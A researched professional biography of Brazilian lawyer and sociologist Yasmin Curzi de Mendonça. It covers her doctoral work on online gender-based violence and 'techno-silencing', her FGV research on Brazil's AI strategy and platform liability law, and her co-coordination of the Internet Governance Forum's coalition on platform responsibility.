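# Yasmin Curzi de Mendonça: a professional biography, from FGV Direito Rio to the University of Virginia

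## Education and doctoral research on online violence, to 2023

Yasmin Curzi de Mendonça is a Brazilian lawyer and sociologist who studies online violence against women and the law governing social networks. She first encountered online violence as a target, when strangers swamped a student group she belonged to. She later took part in debates in Brazil and at a United Nations forum about what social media companies owe their users. Libraries list her theses under Mendonça.

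A few terms recur in her work. A platform is an online service, such as a social network or search engine, that carries and ranks what other people publish. Content moderation covers a platform's decisions to remove, limit, label or leave up what users post. Intermediary liability means the rules on when a platform is legally responsible for what its users publish.

Brazil's rules on platform liability come from the Marco Civil da Internet, its 2014 internet law. Under the original Article 19, if a user posted a defamatory claim about a city councillor, her complaint alone did not make the platform liable. She had to obtain a court order to remove that particular content, and the platform became liable only if it then missed the court's deadline although removal was technically possible. Copyright infringements and intimate images shared without consent were exceptions, where a request from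 the injured person could be enough. Mendonça (2023) explains in her doctoral thesis, *Violência de gênero online*, that the court-order rule was meant to spare platforms from checking every post in advance or deleting doubtful material to be safe. The rule was in force throughout her doctorate, but the Supreme Federal Court has since revised it.

### Degrees and early work on street harassment

Curzi earned undergraduate degrees in law and social sciences at Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV) in Rio de Janeiro and studied on exchange at Université Sorbonne Paris-IV, according to FGV's faculty page *Yasmin Curzi*. She received the social sciences degree in 2014 and seems to have received the law degree later, since her final undergraduate paper, *Enfrentando o assédio público* ("Confronting public harassment"), is from August 2018. By then she had a master's in social sciences from the Pontifical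 Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro (PUC-Rio).

Her examiners there approved the dissertation, Mendonça (2017), *Meu nome não é psiu!* ("My name isn't pssst!"), on 9 May 2017. It is about street harassment and feminist efforts to have the law recognise it as a wrong. Curzi starts from the liberal division between a public sphere of politics and a private sphere of home and family. She argues that because political thinkers placed women in the private sphere, the law never addressed much of what happened to them. Her model for change is sexual harassment at work. Once the American legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon had given that conduct a name and a legal theory, women could seek redress for harm they had previously borne alone.

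Curzi asks whether the same could happen with street harassment. She reviews the categories of American law that the scholar Cynthia Bowman had considered applying to it, including invasion of privacy and intentional infliction of emotional distress. She also looks at legislative attempts in Argentina and Brazil, and asks whether a new offence would be enough by itself. She draws on the philosopher Axel Honneth, who argues that people come to respect themselves when others recognise them as holders of rights, and that a group that lacks this recognition experiences disrespect. Curzi applies this idea both to harassment itself, which restricts women's freedom to move around a city, and to the lack of a clear legal response, which teaches women to treat harassment as trivial. She cites a study of Dar es Salaam, Delhi, Petrozavodsk and Rosario in which few women had reported incidents to the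 police and the most common reaction was to do nothing.

Mendonça's 2018 undergraduate paper sorted remedies for harassment into three types. "Classical" responses punish the harasser. "Institutional-creative" ones try to compensate the victim and restore a more equal relationship, while "supercreative" ones aim to change behaviour enough that the law need not intervene directly. In mid-2019 she presented *Assédio em lugares públicos*, on the same subject, at a Latin American political science congress (Mendonça, 2019). By then she belonged to the Institute of Social and Political Studies of the State University of Rio de Janeiro (IESP-UERJ), where she took her doctorate in sociology. She also began research at FGV's Center for Technology and Society that year.

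Her early roles match these interests. She was the Brazil correspondent for Stop Street Harassment, an NGO based in Washington. According to the author biography published with her May 2026 article, *Algoritmos como instituições da violência de gênero online*, she also spent time at the Center for Justice and International Law, a human rights organisation that litigates in the inter-American system.

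### The attack of July 2015

Curzi opens the thesis with her own account of an episode from her student years. Women at FGV had been telling one another in private about harassment by teachers and fellow students. They founded a feminist group so that nobody would have to complain alone. About a year later, on 11 July 2015, its eleven members joined hashtag campaigns about gender education and harassment, and posted photographs of themselves with signs about their first experiences of harassment.

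Hundreds of fake accounts, and conservative users from well beyond Rio, began sending insults and threats the same day. Someone created a Facebook page billed as the "Anti" version of the group. Within 48 hours, abusive comments filled the members' public posts. The women reported comments and accounts, and Facebook answered some reports with a standard message that it had found no breach of its terms. Curzi also asked more than a thousand contacts to report the hostile page. The page was later renamed and was still online when she wrote the thesis.

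Some members locked their profiles or left the network for a while. Curzi limited hers to friends and went through the attackers' accounts, hoping to find an organiser. She found a few students from her institution among the fake profiles' contacts. She does not remember anyone suggesting a lawsuit, since the abuse seemed to be "only words" from anonymous people. Yet under Article 19, a court order was the step that could have made Facebook liable for leaving the comments up. The group never ran another online campaign.

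Curzi calls this a coordinated attack, meaning a deliberate and synchronised one, as distinct from swarming, in which many users attack the same target at once without necessarily having planned to. Her evidence fits either description. She found connections but no organiser, she gives the volume as "more than 300" comments and shares, and the rejection notice she reproduces comes from a newspaper. For her research, whether the attack was planned matters less than the sequence of abuse, failed complaint and withdrawal. She asks what happens to women with a much larger public if eleven students could be driven offline this way. Brazilian sociologists had written a great deal about violence against women, but in her view they had paid little attention to the companies that run the social networks.

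### MonitorA and the 2020 elections

Curzi studied more prominent targets in 2020, when she worked on MonitorA, a project that monitored online abuse during that year's municipal elections. The feminist magazine AzMina ran it with InternetLab, a Brazilian research centre on internet policy. Curzi wrote the glossaries of hateful terms, and Volt Data Lab built the tool that searched Twitter, YouTube and Instagram for them. The team followed 123 candidate profiles. In the first round, it examined 93,335 tweets to women candidates and found misogynist, racist or otherwise offensive terms in 11% of them.

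That share comes to roughly 10,300 tweets, but only 1,261 contained insults addressed directly to a candidate, or about 40 a day. The larger figure is a better measure of the language around the candidates than of attacks on them, because a word list can also catch tweets that quote or condemn an offensive term. The sample covers only women, so it cannot show by itself that they received more abuse than men. Curzi's own summary for AzMina was that the kind of abuse differs, with men tending to be insulted for what they do and women for what they are.

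Moral insults made up 42% of the classified abuse, insults about weight 27% and attempts to discredit the candidate 18%. Racism accounted for 0.24%, which would be three tweets if the base is the 1,261 direct insults. Yet the project also found that Black candidates such as Benedita da Silva, who ran for mayor of Rio, faced especially aggressive attacks combining racism and misogyny. Some of the racist abuse may have been counted under other headings, such as insults about looks, and a count by category is a poor measure of severity.

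MonitorA's report called for legislation, faster complaint channels and more openness about what platforms remove. The legislative report on the bill that became Law 14.192 of 2021, which made political violence against women a crime, cited the project. In her thesis, Curzi objects that the law protects women but not LGBTQIA+ people who are attacked on grounds of gender, and that it places no duty on platforms. She says these two gaps, along with the platforms' own inaction, led her to her doctoral subject.

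### Eight interviews

Examiners approved Curzi's thesis on 19 December 2023. In it, she examines what online gender-based violence means to women in public roles and to the main social media companies in Brazil. The term covers online attacks, threats, hate speech and similar abuse that target people because of their gender. Curzi treats such abuse as a continuation of offline violence, but one that stays available, keeps changing form and crosses borders. She returned to the subject in a 2026 book.

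Curzi had hoped to interview at least twenty women, but the politicians she had in mind were busy with the 2020 and 2022 elections. She ended up with eight interviewees: four journalists, three politicians and the feminist blogger Lola Aronovich. She chose them because she knew, or others told her, that they had been attacked online. She spoke to them by video, using a loose script about each woman's experience, how she responded, and what she would change in platform rules or the courts. Curzi worried that such research can make people relive an attack for the researcher's benefit. In July 2021 she was a paid specialist at workshops on this problem that the NGOs Chayn and End Cyber Abuse held for researchers.

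The main finding is self-silencing, by which Curzi means that women post less, avoid topics or leave a network to prevent further attacks. The chapter on journalists takes its title from the words "my choice was to silence myself". Other women stayed online but became more careful. Malu Fernandes, a local politician in the state of São Paulo, described weighing how to invite male voters to a video call about her programme, because she feared that a man might take the invitation as a personal advance.

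Ane Sollar, who also ran in 2020, said that nothing online had been traumatic enough to change how she behaved, but on her team's advice she stopped posting some of her more personal content during the campaign. She had expected trouble when she canvassed on the dating app Tinder, but faced more harassment on Facebook.

Mendonça's discussion of race in her thesis draws heavily on the account of a Black television journalist identified as "Ana". Soon after joining a broadcaster, Ana received a wave of racist messages while working live on air. She said that racism was familiar to her, but that the speed and public exposure of the attack shook her. She later largely withdrew from social networks. Mendonça concludes that Black and brown women, like the other interviewees, see gender as a cause of the violence, but also face the added burden of racism.

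Several of the women also distrusted the available remedies. The journalist Patrícia Figueiredo had seen reported posts stay online and thought platforms were especially bad at spotting accounts that act together. She and a colleague, Bárbara Libório, feared that a lawsuit could bring retaliation through the courts. Juliana Dal Piva, another journalist, thought victims should sue anyway, because a victory might change how institutions behave.

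The eight interviews are good evidence of how an attack can lead to silence. They show what the women feared, whom they asked for help and which activities they gave up, and Sollar's case shows that reactions vary. They cannot show how common any of this is. Every interviewee was a woman who had been attacked, so there is no comparison with women who had not been attacked or with men in the same jobs. Women who had left public life would also have been harder to find, so the sample could underrepresent the most complete form of silence. The interviewees' beliefs about a platform's algorithm reflect their experience of the platform but are weak evidence of how the algorithm works.

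### What the companies announced

To examine the companies' side, Curzi studied their official announcements about user safety. The researchers Rosalie Gillett, Zahra Stardust and Jean Burgess gave her a collection of 498 posts from 2016 to 2021. She removed those from TikTok and Tinder, which left 410 in English from Google, Meta and Twitter (now X). She then gathered another 102 posts for Brazil or in Portuguese, read them all herself and sorted them by subject.

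| Subject of the announcement | English set | Portuguese set |
|---|---|---|
| Online gender-based violence | 6 | 3 |
| Bullying and harassment | 3 | 6 |
| Hate speech | 10 | 5 |
| Children and adolescents | 19 | 7 |

Online gender-based violence was the subject of about 1.5% of the English announcements and 3% of the Portuguese ones. Three Portuguese announcements, all from Meta, covered it, compared with 23 on disinformation. Curzi infers that the companies gave gender-based violence low priority.

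The English figures contain some mistakes. The rows of the thesis's table add up to 370 instead of 410, and the rows for privacy and for children are identical, which looks like a copying error. The text and the table also give different totals for the three largest subjects. These mistakes don't affect the count of posts on gender-based violence, which is six in both.

The inference is less secure than the count. An announcement shows what a company wanted to publicise, which may differ from what it removed or spent money on. A post about hate speech may also deal with abuse of women but be classified under another heading, and Curzi notes how closely the subjects overlap.

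Because of that overlap, she found platform rules ambiguous. Researchers often use "cyberbullying" for children and "harassment" for adults, but victims use both words when they file complaints. Meta merged the two in its community rules in April 2019. Abuse of women may fall under either term or under hate speech, so a woman who wants to report it must first guess which rule the platform will apply.

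### Techno-silencing

Interviewees described women silencing themselves after other users attacked them. Curzi also examines the role of private platforms through her concept of techno-silencing, which refers to platform practices that restrict people's expression, including failures to moderate abuse.

Drawing on the essayist Rebecca Solnit, Curzi treats violence against women as a way to attack their voice, meaning their standing to speak and be believed. She also returns to her earlier work on street harassment. Both in the street and online, the women targeted are left to keep themselves safe. Those harassed in the street change their route, hours or clothes, and those harassed online change what they say.

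She then addresses a standard objection to regulating speech. American courts have long worried about a "chilling effect", in which people hold back lawful speech for fear of breaking a rule. The legal scholar Mary Anne Franks replies that courts have largely assumed this effect without evidence, and that threats and harassment silence people too. Curzi adopts this argument. If Franks is right, a platform that leaves abuse alone also limits free expression, because some of its users will stop speaking.

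Curzi then argues that platforms themselves take part in online violence, because a network funded by advertising needs people to keep posting and reacting. She cites studies finding that moral outrage attracts engagement, and concludes that platforms have a commercial reason to recommend it. Automated moderation systems learn from examples that people have labelled. When those examples represent a language or a group badly, the systems may delete legitimate posts and miss abusive ones. Curzi's example of the first error is Aronovich's blog, which received an "adult content" label that platforms also apply to discussion of rape, abortion and domestic violence.

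From this, Curzi identifies three forms of techno-silencing: poor automated moderation, failure to act on abuse, and the amplification of hateful content. The evidence for them is uneven. Her interviewees give direct examples of ignored complaints and wrongly restricted posts. For amplification, she relies mainly on other people's studies and does not measure how any platform ranked the attacks on these eight women. She also describes the platforms' role inconsistently. In the introduction she says moderation marginalises women "inadvertently", but in the conclusion she says platforms are "actively" helping to perpetuate the violence. A commercial incentive makes the stronger claim plausible but does not prove it.

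The three forms also call for different remedies, which can conflict. Curzi recognizes that women risk both going unprotected against abuse and facing private censorship of legitimate criticism. A duty to remove posts faster would help someone in Ana's position, but it could cause a writer like Aronovich to lose even more of her audience. Changes to what a platform recommends could reduce the reach of an attack without deleting anything, though they would do little for a woman whose own page is already full of threats.

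## Research and teaching at FGV Direito Rio, 2019 to 2024

While working on her doctorate, Curzi was also a researcher at the Center for Technology and Society (CTS-FGV). The center is part of FGV's law school, FGV Direito Rio, and studies how the law should treat digital technology. According to *AI Regulation in Brazil* (Belli, Gaspar and Curzi, 2022), CTS-FGV started the open process that produced the Marco Civil, the internet law that Curzi's thesis discusses, and ran it jointly with the Ministry of Justice and the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee.

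Luca Belli, a law professor at FGV, leads the center and its CyberBRICS project, which compares digital policies, such as those on data protection and cybersecurity, in Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Curzi was an associate researcher on the project. Her most frequent co-authors on AI were Belli and Walter Gaspar, another researcher at the center.

### Posts at FGV and elsewhere

Curzi's posts as a CTS-FGV researcher and as coordinator of the law school's Diversity and Inclusion Program seem to have ended in 2024, while her professorship at FGV continued. A biography in the online magazine Bot Populi dates the research post to 2019–2024 and the diversity post to 2023–2024, but still calls her a professor at FGV. FGV's undated faculty page lists all three posts as current, with the research post starting in 2019. That page is almost certainly older than the magazine's biography,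 because the biography includes her fellowship at the University of Virginia, which the university's Digital Technology for Democracy Lab dates to 2024–26.

She also taught as a guest professor on FGV's LL.M. courses in law, innovation and technology. Her diversity post overlapped with her research. According to FGV Law School, she coordinated a digital safety study group for both the diversity program and CTS-FGV, covering hate speech and online political violence that targets people for their gender, race or ethnicity.

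From 2023 to 2025, Curzi coordinated a European Union-funded project at FGV, listed as "Media and Democracy" on her faculty page and as "Digital Media and Conflict Prevention" in her Bot Populi biography. These are probably the same project, since the dates, funder and her role match, although neither biography connects the two names.

Outside the university, she was a member of the National Cybersecurity Committee, part of the Presidency of the Republic, and of the executive committee of the Platform Governance Research Network. She was vice-president of the commission on freedom of expression in the digital world at the Rio de Janeiro section of the Brazilian bar. She had been a consultant to GIZ, the German development agency.

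### The report on Brazil's AI strategy

Brazil's Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation adopted a national AI strategy, known as EBIA, in April 2021. Curzi and Gaspar published their assessment, *Artificial Intelligence in Brazil Still Lacks a Strategy*, the following month. Their abridged version, *Artificial Intelligence in Brazil still needs a strategy*, compares EBIA to a letter of intent.

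They criticize the ministry for not naming the bodies responsible for carrying out the strategy, setting no measurable targets, and writing many of its "strategic actions" in very general terms. They also say it made little use of the expert advice it received in a public consultation, neglected the available methods for making AI systems transparent and explainable, and cited research on AI in policing without taking in its findings.

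The first two are based on a comparison with the government's earlier work. The decrees behind Brazil's digital transformation system and its Internet of Things plan each created a governance body, and the Brazilian Strategy for Digital Transformation had measurable benchmarks in each of its nine areas. The ministry could have copied these features.

As an example of vagueness, Gaspar and Curzi de Mendonça cite an action that consists of "stimulating" transparency and respect for human rights. They regard this as an objective rather than an action, since it leaves open who would do what. Participants in the consultation had offered more specific material. Brasscom, a technology industry association, cited Singapore's AI framework, which derives good practices from its principles, and the association Data Privacy Brasil cited the 2018 Toronto Declaration, which lists detailed actions.

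The criticism about policing is the most substantive. The ministry cited a study of facial recognition in Brazil by the Igarapé Institute, a think tank. The study found that video surveillance did little to reduce crime, and that the authorities adopting facial recognition were collecting detailed data on individuals even before Brazil had a data protection law. Neither finding is clear in the strategy. The ministry acknowledged that such systems can discriminate and perform badly, but still supported their use and left the necessary standards to other, unnamed "regulatory bodies."

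Curzi had a stake in the complaint about the consultation. CTS-FGV had submitted a contribution calling for an independent regulator able to review and license algorithmic decision systems, and she had co-written the center's 2020 policy paper on the subject. She and Gaspar were therefore partly objecting that the ministry had passed over their own center's advice. The comparison with earlier government strategies is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the merits of that advice.

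The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation soon dealt with part of the first criticism by setting up a Governance Committee for the strategy, which first met in May 2021. In 2025 the ministry published a new national plan, *AI for the Good of All*.

### The "anti-Collingridge" argument

Curzi and Gaspar then joined Belli in a longer study of Brazilian AI policy up to the first half of 2022. It appeared in Computer Law and Security Review, as Belli and colleagues note on the CyberBRICS website. They reviewed the literature and official documents on AI governance in the United States, the European Union, China and Brazil. For Brazil, they also examined the strategy, the attendance records of the new Governance Committee and the AI bill then before the Senate, Bill 21/2020. Their legal criticisms apply to that bill, which has since failed.

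Their central claim starts from the Collingridge dilemma, a standard problem in regulating technology. A government can still shape a technology while it is new, but doesn't yet know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are visible, the technology is so widely used that it is hard to change.

Belli and colleagues call Brazil's approach "anti-Collingridge" because they think it secured neither advantage. Policymakers were moving early but made little effort to learn from the people they consulted, and their proposed rules were too light to have much effect on how AI developed. Belli and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence.

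The first is again the consultation, which ran from December 2019 to March 2020. Participants published 908 contributions on a government website and sent 12 more directly to the ministry. The final strategy contained 73 actions, but no clear measures of success, precise timelines, budget or assignment of responsibility. The paper concludes that the ministry made little use of the contributions. It does not count how many suggestions reached the final text, so its evidence is mainly the contrast between the detailed submissions and the general strategy that resulted.

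Their second kind of evidence, which is the most original part of the study, concerns the Governance Committee. Official bodies in Brazil usually sort participants into government, business, academia and civil society by legal form, so the National Confederation of Industry counts as civil society because it is a non-profit. The authors reclassified everyone at the committee's first four meetings by the interests they were likely to represent, and put business associations in a separate category.

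At the first meeting, 34 people came from government and 20 from business associations, together two-thirds of those present. If each institution is counted once, the share is still 61%. The pattern held at the later meetings. The National Data Protection Authority (ANPD), whose work overlaps heavily with AI, appeared only at the fourth. It was also missing from the working group on legislation and ethics, whose members included Facebook, IBM and Microsoft as well as the watchdog Transparência Brasil. By December 2021, that group had met twice and produced nothing concrete.

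The ministry did not explain how it chose the institutions it invited. The authors wrote to the committee's contact address asking to attend and got no answer. Because the meetings were closed, outsiders had little besides attendance by which to judge influence. Attendance is an imperfect guide, since one academic may sway a meeting where twenty lobbyists say nothing. The authors contrast these closed meetings with the open process behind the Marco Civil.

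The third kind of evidence is the bill itself. Deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced it in February 2020, and the Chamber of Deputies passed it in September 2021 after a fast-track procedure. It had ten articles, whereas the European Commission's proposed AI Act had 85. The paper accepts that a light approach can be reasonable, but objects that parts of this bill conflicted with the General Data Protection Law (LGPD), which was already in force.

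One conflict concerned discrimination. The LGPD forbids processing personal data for unlawful or abusive discriminatory purposes, while the bill provided only for mitigating the possibility that someone would use an AI system in that way. Another concerned transparency. Under Article 20 of the LGPD, people can request a review of any fully automated decision that affects their interests and ask for the criteria behind it. The bill would have limited transparency about a system's general criteria to cases that potentially posed a considerable risk to fundamental rights. If a lender's software turned down a loan, the applicant could ask why under the LGPD, but under the bill might first have had to show that the risk was serious enough. The paper treats this as a restriction of the existing right but does not work out which law a court would apply if both were in force.

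They also criticize the bill's liability rule. By default, a person harmed by an AI system would have had to prove intent or fault by someone who developed or operated it. Most people cannot tell where such a system failed or who caused the failure, and some do not know that an AI system was involved. Belli and colleagues compare this burden to the *probatio diabolica* of Roman law, a requirement for proof that nobody can supply.

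How much this objection matters depends on how many cases the default would have covered. After public hearings, the deputies added strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for consumer relations and made bodies that provide public services liable for damage their agents cause. The paper reports both changes, yet it still lists consumer protection among the bill's conflicts with existing law and later discusses the burden of proof as if there were no exceptions. The default would have mattered most outside those two areas, perhaps for a job applicant screened out by a private employer's software.

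They also reject a rival Senate bill's proposal to subject every automated decision to human supervision as needlessly burdensome for low-risk uses. They would base liability on a system's use, risk and autonomy, each company's role and the user's vulnerability.

The evidence supports a charge of poor policymaking better than it supports the label. Collingridge's information problem concerns effects nobody can know until people use a technology widely. The 920 contributions were mostly advice and forecasts, so a ministry that had read every one carefully would still have faced the dilemma. Avoiding some of the bill's faults, such as its clash with the LGPD, required no foresight.

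### Lessons from the data protection law

The authors use the LGPD both as a standard for judging the bill and as their main example of what happens after Congress passes such a law. They consider it a "powerful ally" for regulating AI, and note that Article 20 may be even stronger than its European counterpart because it covers any automated decision that affects any interest of the person concerned. But they doubt that companies could comply with it in practice. The law entitles people to "clear and adequate" information about the criteria for a decision, but ANPD had not explained what this meant for a system that weighs a vast number of variables.

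ANPD was poorly placed to provide that guidance. The government had set it up only in November 2020. By mid-2022 it had doubled its staff, but only to 72, mostly officials on loan from other agencies with little experience of data protection. Two or three had a technical background, according to an unofficial estimate from ANPD employees. The authority had also answered directly to the President's office until an executive order in June 2022 gave it autonomy. Bill 21/2020 would have left AI regulation to existing agencies rather than create a new regulator, so ANPD would have had to handle AI and personal data on top of a long list of unfinished rules.

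The authors conclude from this experience that passing a well-designed law is only an early phase of regulation. They ask for AI rules that fit the LGPD and the national strategy, and for designated, funded bodies to apply them. They also call for more public hearings and a broader group of experts. The Senate had appointed a commission of jurists in early 2022 to improve the AI bills. Belli and colleagues praise its consultations but note the criticism that all its members were lawyers and none was Black.

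If ANPD could barely enforce the law it already had, a stricter AI bill would have faced the same problem, even with better consultation.

### What replaced Bill 21/2020

The commission's report led to a new proposal, Bill 2338/2023, according to Latinoamérica21. The Senate passed an amended version on 10 December 2024. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the text sorts AI systems by level of risk, based on their effect on people's lives and fundamental rights, and sets different rules for each level. This is closer to what Belli, Gaspar and Curzi had wanted, although many others had also asked for it and the European Union had already proposed it. The Senate shelved Bill 21/2020 as moot on the day it passed the new bill, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020*.

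The new bill has moved slowly since. It went to the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*. In May 2025, Congresso em Foco reported that a special committee would examine it, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. In June 2026, Ribeiro was still writing his report, and the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, made a vote conditional on agreement with the Senate, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026). A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would not take place until after the October elections.

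On 1 October the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). It was still there on 5 November, when *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) highlighted a provision that would make AI developers pay rights holders. Brazil therefore still has no general AI law, more than five years after Curzi and Gaspar's report.

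### Platform liability and the Supreme Court

CTS-FGV was working on platform law in the same years. FGV Law School describes a project on regulating online content that was meant to produce articles, a book and a proposed amendment to the legislation. In 2023 Curzi published an article on the Marco Civil in the law journal Civilistica with Dias, Belli, Gaspar and Nicolo Zingales, who also worked with her and Belli at the UN Internet Governance Forum. They proposed that a platform's liability rise with risk. Article 19 let a platform wait for a court order whether the post was a disputed restaurant review or a call to attack someone.

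The main free-expression objection is that platforms would delete lawful posts to be safe, the same concern that lay behind the court-order rule. Liability that rises with risk can partly address this, because it can keep the court-order rule for ordinary disputes and reserve heavier duties for serious dangers. But somebody at the platform still has to decide which category a post belongs to, and will sometimes get it wrong.

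The Supreme Federal Court adopted a graduated system of its own on 26 June 2025. It held by eight votes to three that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional because the general rule gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. Until Congress legislates, a platform can be liable if it receives a complaint about criminal or otherwise unlawful content and leaves it up. The court-order rule still applies to offences against honour, such as defamation, and to email and private messaging.

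The Court was stricter about paid advertising, boosted posts and bot networks, where it presumes the platform liable unless the company shows that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time. Platforms must also act against the mass circulation of certain very serious content, including crimes against women because of their gender. They are liable for this content only if they systemically fail to prevent or remove it, so one overlooked post is not enough.

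If the ruling had applied in 2015, when hundreds of fake accounts attacked the FGV students, Facebook could have been liable for ignoring the women's complaints about threats or inauthentic accounts. They would probably still have needed to go to court over comments that were merely insulting.

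## Coordinating the Internet Governance Forum's platform coalition, from 2021

In 2021, while still a doctoral student, Curzi became co-coordinator of the Dynamic Coalition on Platform Responsibility (DCPR), an international working group on platforms at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF). The United Nations convenes the IGF so that governments, companies, academics and civil society can discuss internet policy. Every year from 2021 to 2024, the coalition published a book or paper to accompany its session at the forum's annual meeting.

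### How a dynamic coalition works

Dynamic coalitions date from the first Internet Governance Forum (IGF) meeting, in Athens in 2006, when some participants wanted to keep working between annual meetings. Twenty-two were active by October 2021, according to the IGF's *IGF Dynamic Coalitions* (2021). To start one, organizers send the IGF secretariat a statement of why it is needed, an action plan, a contact person, a mailing list and the names of members from at least three stakeholder groups, such as government, business and civil society. Anyone can join, usually by subscribing to the mailing list. Members are expected to record dissenting views in their papers, and they must file an annual report to be considered for their own session at the next meeting.

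An IGF coalition runs itself and has no part in the forum's decision-making. Its papers are not binding, so governments and platforms can ignore them. The work is voluntary, and the coordinators are often the most active members. Curzi's post therefore gave her no authority over platforms, but probably a good deal of influence over what the coalition studied and whom it invited to speak.

The Dynamic Coalition on Platform Responsibility (DCPR) began in 2014. Its *2024 Annual Report* gives the year as 2019, but this is almost certainly a mistake, because the *2025 Annual Report* again gives 2014 and the coalition has a report of a session it held that year.

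The central idea of the Dynamic Coalition on Platform Responsibility (DCPR) is "platform responsibility", a term the coalition says it coined. The idea builds on the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which states must protect human rights, companies must respect them, and people whose rights are violated should have a remedy. The coalition applies these principles to the rules that platforms write and enforce themselves. Its *DCPR contribution to the IGF 2021 issue areas* (2021) asks companies to commit publicly to human rights, to check for and reduce the harm they do to those rights, and to have a process for remedying it. By that standard, the FGV students who reported abuse to Facebook in 2015 had a way to complain but little prospect of a remedy.

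The Guiding Principles are not a treaty, but Rolf Weber, a law professor at the University of Zurich and a regular contributor to the coalition, argued at its 2022 session that they were becoming "relatively hard" as governments wrote them into law, though mainly in Europe and a few other rich countries.

### Curzi's appointment

Curzi replaced Nicolo Zingales, her co-author on intermediary liability, as coordinator alongside Luca Belli, the coalition's founder and the head of CTS-FGV. In the IGF Coalition on Platform Responsibility's *Annual Report* for 2021, the coalition said it wanted new voices, a better gender balance among its coordinators and closer ties with the Platform Governance Research Network, with which she already worked. It also said that appointing a young Latin American woman made the group more diverse. It didn't mention her research on online violence, although that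 work is about what platforms owe their users. Both coordinators now came from the same research center in Rio, which limited the gain in diversity.

Zingales remained involved. He edited the coalition's 2021 book with Belli and Curzi, and was a co-author of its 2024 report.

Belli and Curzi probably both still coordinate the DCPR, but the last direct evidence is from December 2024. Opening a session at that year's IGF in Riyadh, Curzi said that she coordinated the coalition with Belli, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *DC-PR & IRPC* (2024). The annual reports for 2024 and 2025 record no significant internal changes, but they don't name the coordinators. Digital Watch's *IGF Intersessional Work Session* lists Belli as co-chair of two other dynamic coalitions but not of this one. This is weak evidence that he has left, because the list may only show the groups he was representing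 that day.

### A shared vocabulary

The first publication during Curzi's time as coordinator was the *Glossary of Platform Law and Policy Terms* (2021), which defines and discusses 100 terms. A working group of 24 people, including all three editors, prepared it over two years and asked outsiders to comment on the drafts. The IGF Coalition on Platform Responsibility turned it into a wiki in January 2022 so that others could keep improving it, according to the coalition's *contribution to the Global Digital Compact*, a submission to UN talks on digital policy.

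The Glossary is a reference work, so its only real recommendation is that people making platform policy define terms the same way. Curzi's thesis shows why this matters, since women reporting abuse had to guess which of a platform's overlapping categories covered it. Shared definitions would help regulators compare platforms, but only if the platforms adopted them too.

### The 2022 paper on transparency

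The coalition had planned to spend 2022 on platform interoperability (making competing services work together) and on letting users take their data elsewhere. Its main product that year was instead a paper on disclosure, *Towards meaningful and interoperable transparency for digital platforms*, which Belli and Curzi wrote with five others, including Weber, as a framework for policymakers. In the paper, "interoperable" means that countries with different laws would ask platforms for information in compatible terms.

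Belli explained the proposals at the IGF session, which Curzi co-moderated (transcript in Internet Governance Forum, *IGF 2022 Day 2 DCPR Platform responsibilities in times of conflict*, 2022). He said that almost every plan to regulate platforms calls for transparency, but that the commitment is meaningless if each company can decide what to disclose. The paper proposes that companies provide useful information on how they apply their terms of service and how their automated moderation works. It also proposes giving users more control over that moderation, possibly including a way to opt out.

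One of its recommendations is that platforms publish more than the number of posts they remove. Suppose a platform announces that it removed 1,000 posts for harassment last month. It may have acted on up to 80% of the posts users reported if they reported 1,250, but on 2% at most if they reported 50,000. The platform would therefore have to disclose how many posts people reported, which ones it removed and what other measures it could have used.

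Even then, nobody outside the company would know whether its decisions were right, so the paper also calls for independent regulators and researchers to be able to check them. An auditor might examine 100 of the removed posts and 100 of the rejected complaints, and find that 30 of the posts were by women quoting abuse to condemn it and 40 of the complaints were about real threats. The platform would then be making both errors Curzi describes in her thesis, deleting legitimate speech and leaving abuse up, and nobody could have detected either from the original figure of 1,000.

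The speakers also pointed out how hard this would be. Nicolas Suzor, a law professor and member of Meta's Oversight Board, said the "accuracy" that platforms report for their moderation software is usually how often it agrees with human moderators, so software that copies the moderators' prejudices would score well. He suggested testing the software on posts that members of the affected groups had helped to choose.

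Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, supported access for researchers but warned that police could use the same channels to watch activists. Weber noted that more disclosure can confuse people. Belli conceded that most regulators could not make sense of the data even if they had it.

Suzor's last point was that he did not know how to measure whether a platform amplifies or hides a post, because there is no neutral ranking to compare it with. This point matters most for Curzi's own work, because amplification is the form of techno-silencing for which her thesis has the least direct evidence. Better access to data would help but would not by itself settle what counts as amplification.

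In the discussion, Curzi spoke mainly about who gets access to data. She said that researchers in the Global South face "several power imbalances" when they seek information from platforms or try to take part in drafting rules, and therefore need international coalitions. She also worried that national platform laws were fragmenting the internet. Vittorio Bertola, of the software company Open-Xchange, replied that some fragmentation is desirable because democratic countries should be able to set their own rules on content.

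The coalition sent the paper to a UNESCO consultation on platform regulation. In February 2023, Curzi spoke on a panel about transparency in algorithms at a related UNESCO conference. The other speakers included Google's head of human rights and the rapporteur of the Brazilian Senate's commission of jurists on AI.

### Comparing four sets of rules

In *A New Generation of Platform Regulations* (2023), the coalition examined Brazil's "fake news" bill, the EU's Digital Services Act, India's information technology rules and China's rules on recommendation algorithms. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *DCPR A new generation of platform regulations* (2023), Belli said at the launch in Japan that the coalition had chosen these four because they covered almost half the world's population, not because they were the best.

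The paper considers how each set of rules could affect free expression, privacy and due process. It offers policymakers a possible framework that draws on UNESCO's guidelines. According to the Dynamic Coalition on Platform Responsibility's *2023 Yearly Report* (2023), the aim is a safe and fair global online environment that respects human rights without fragmenting the internet.

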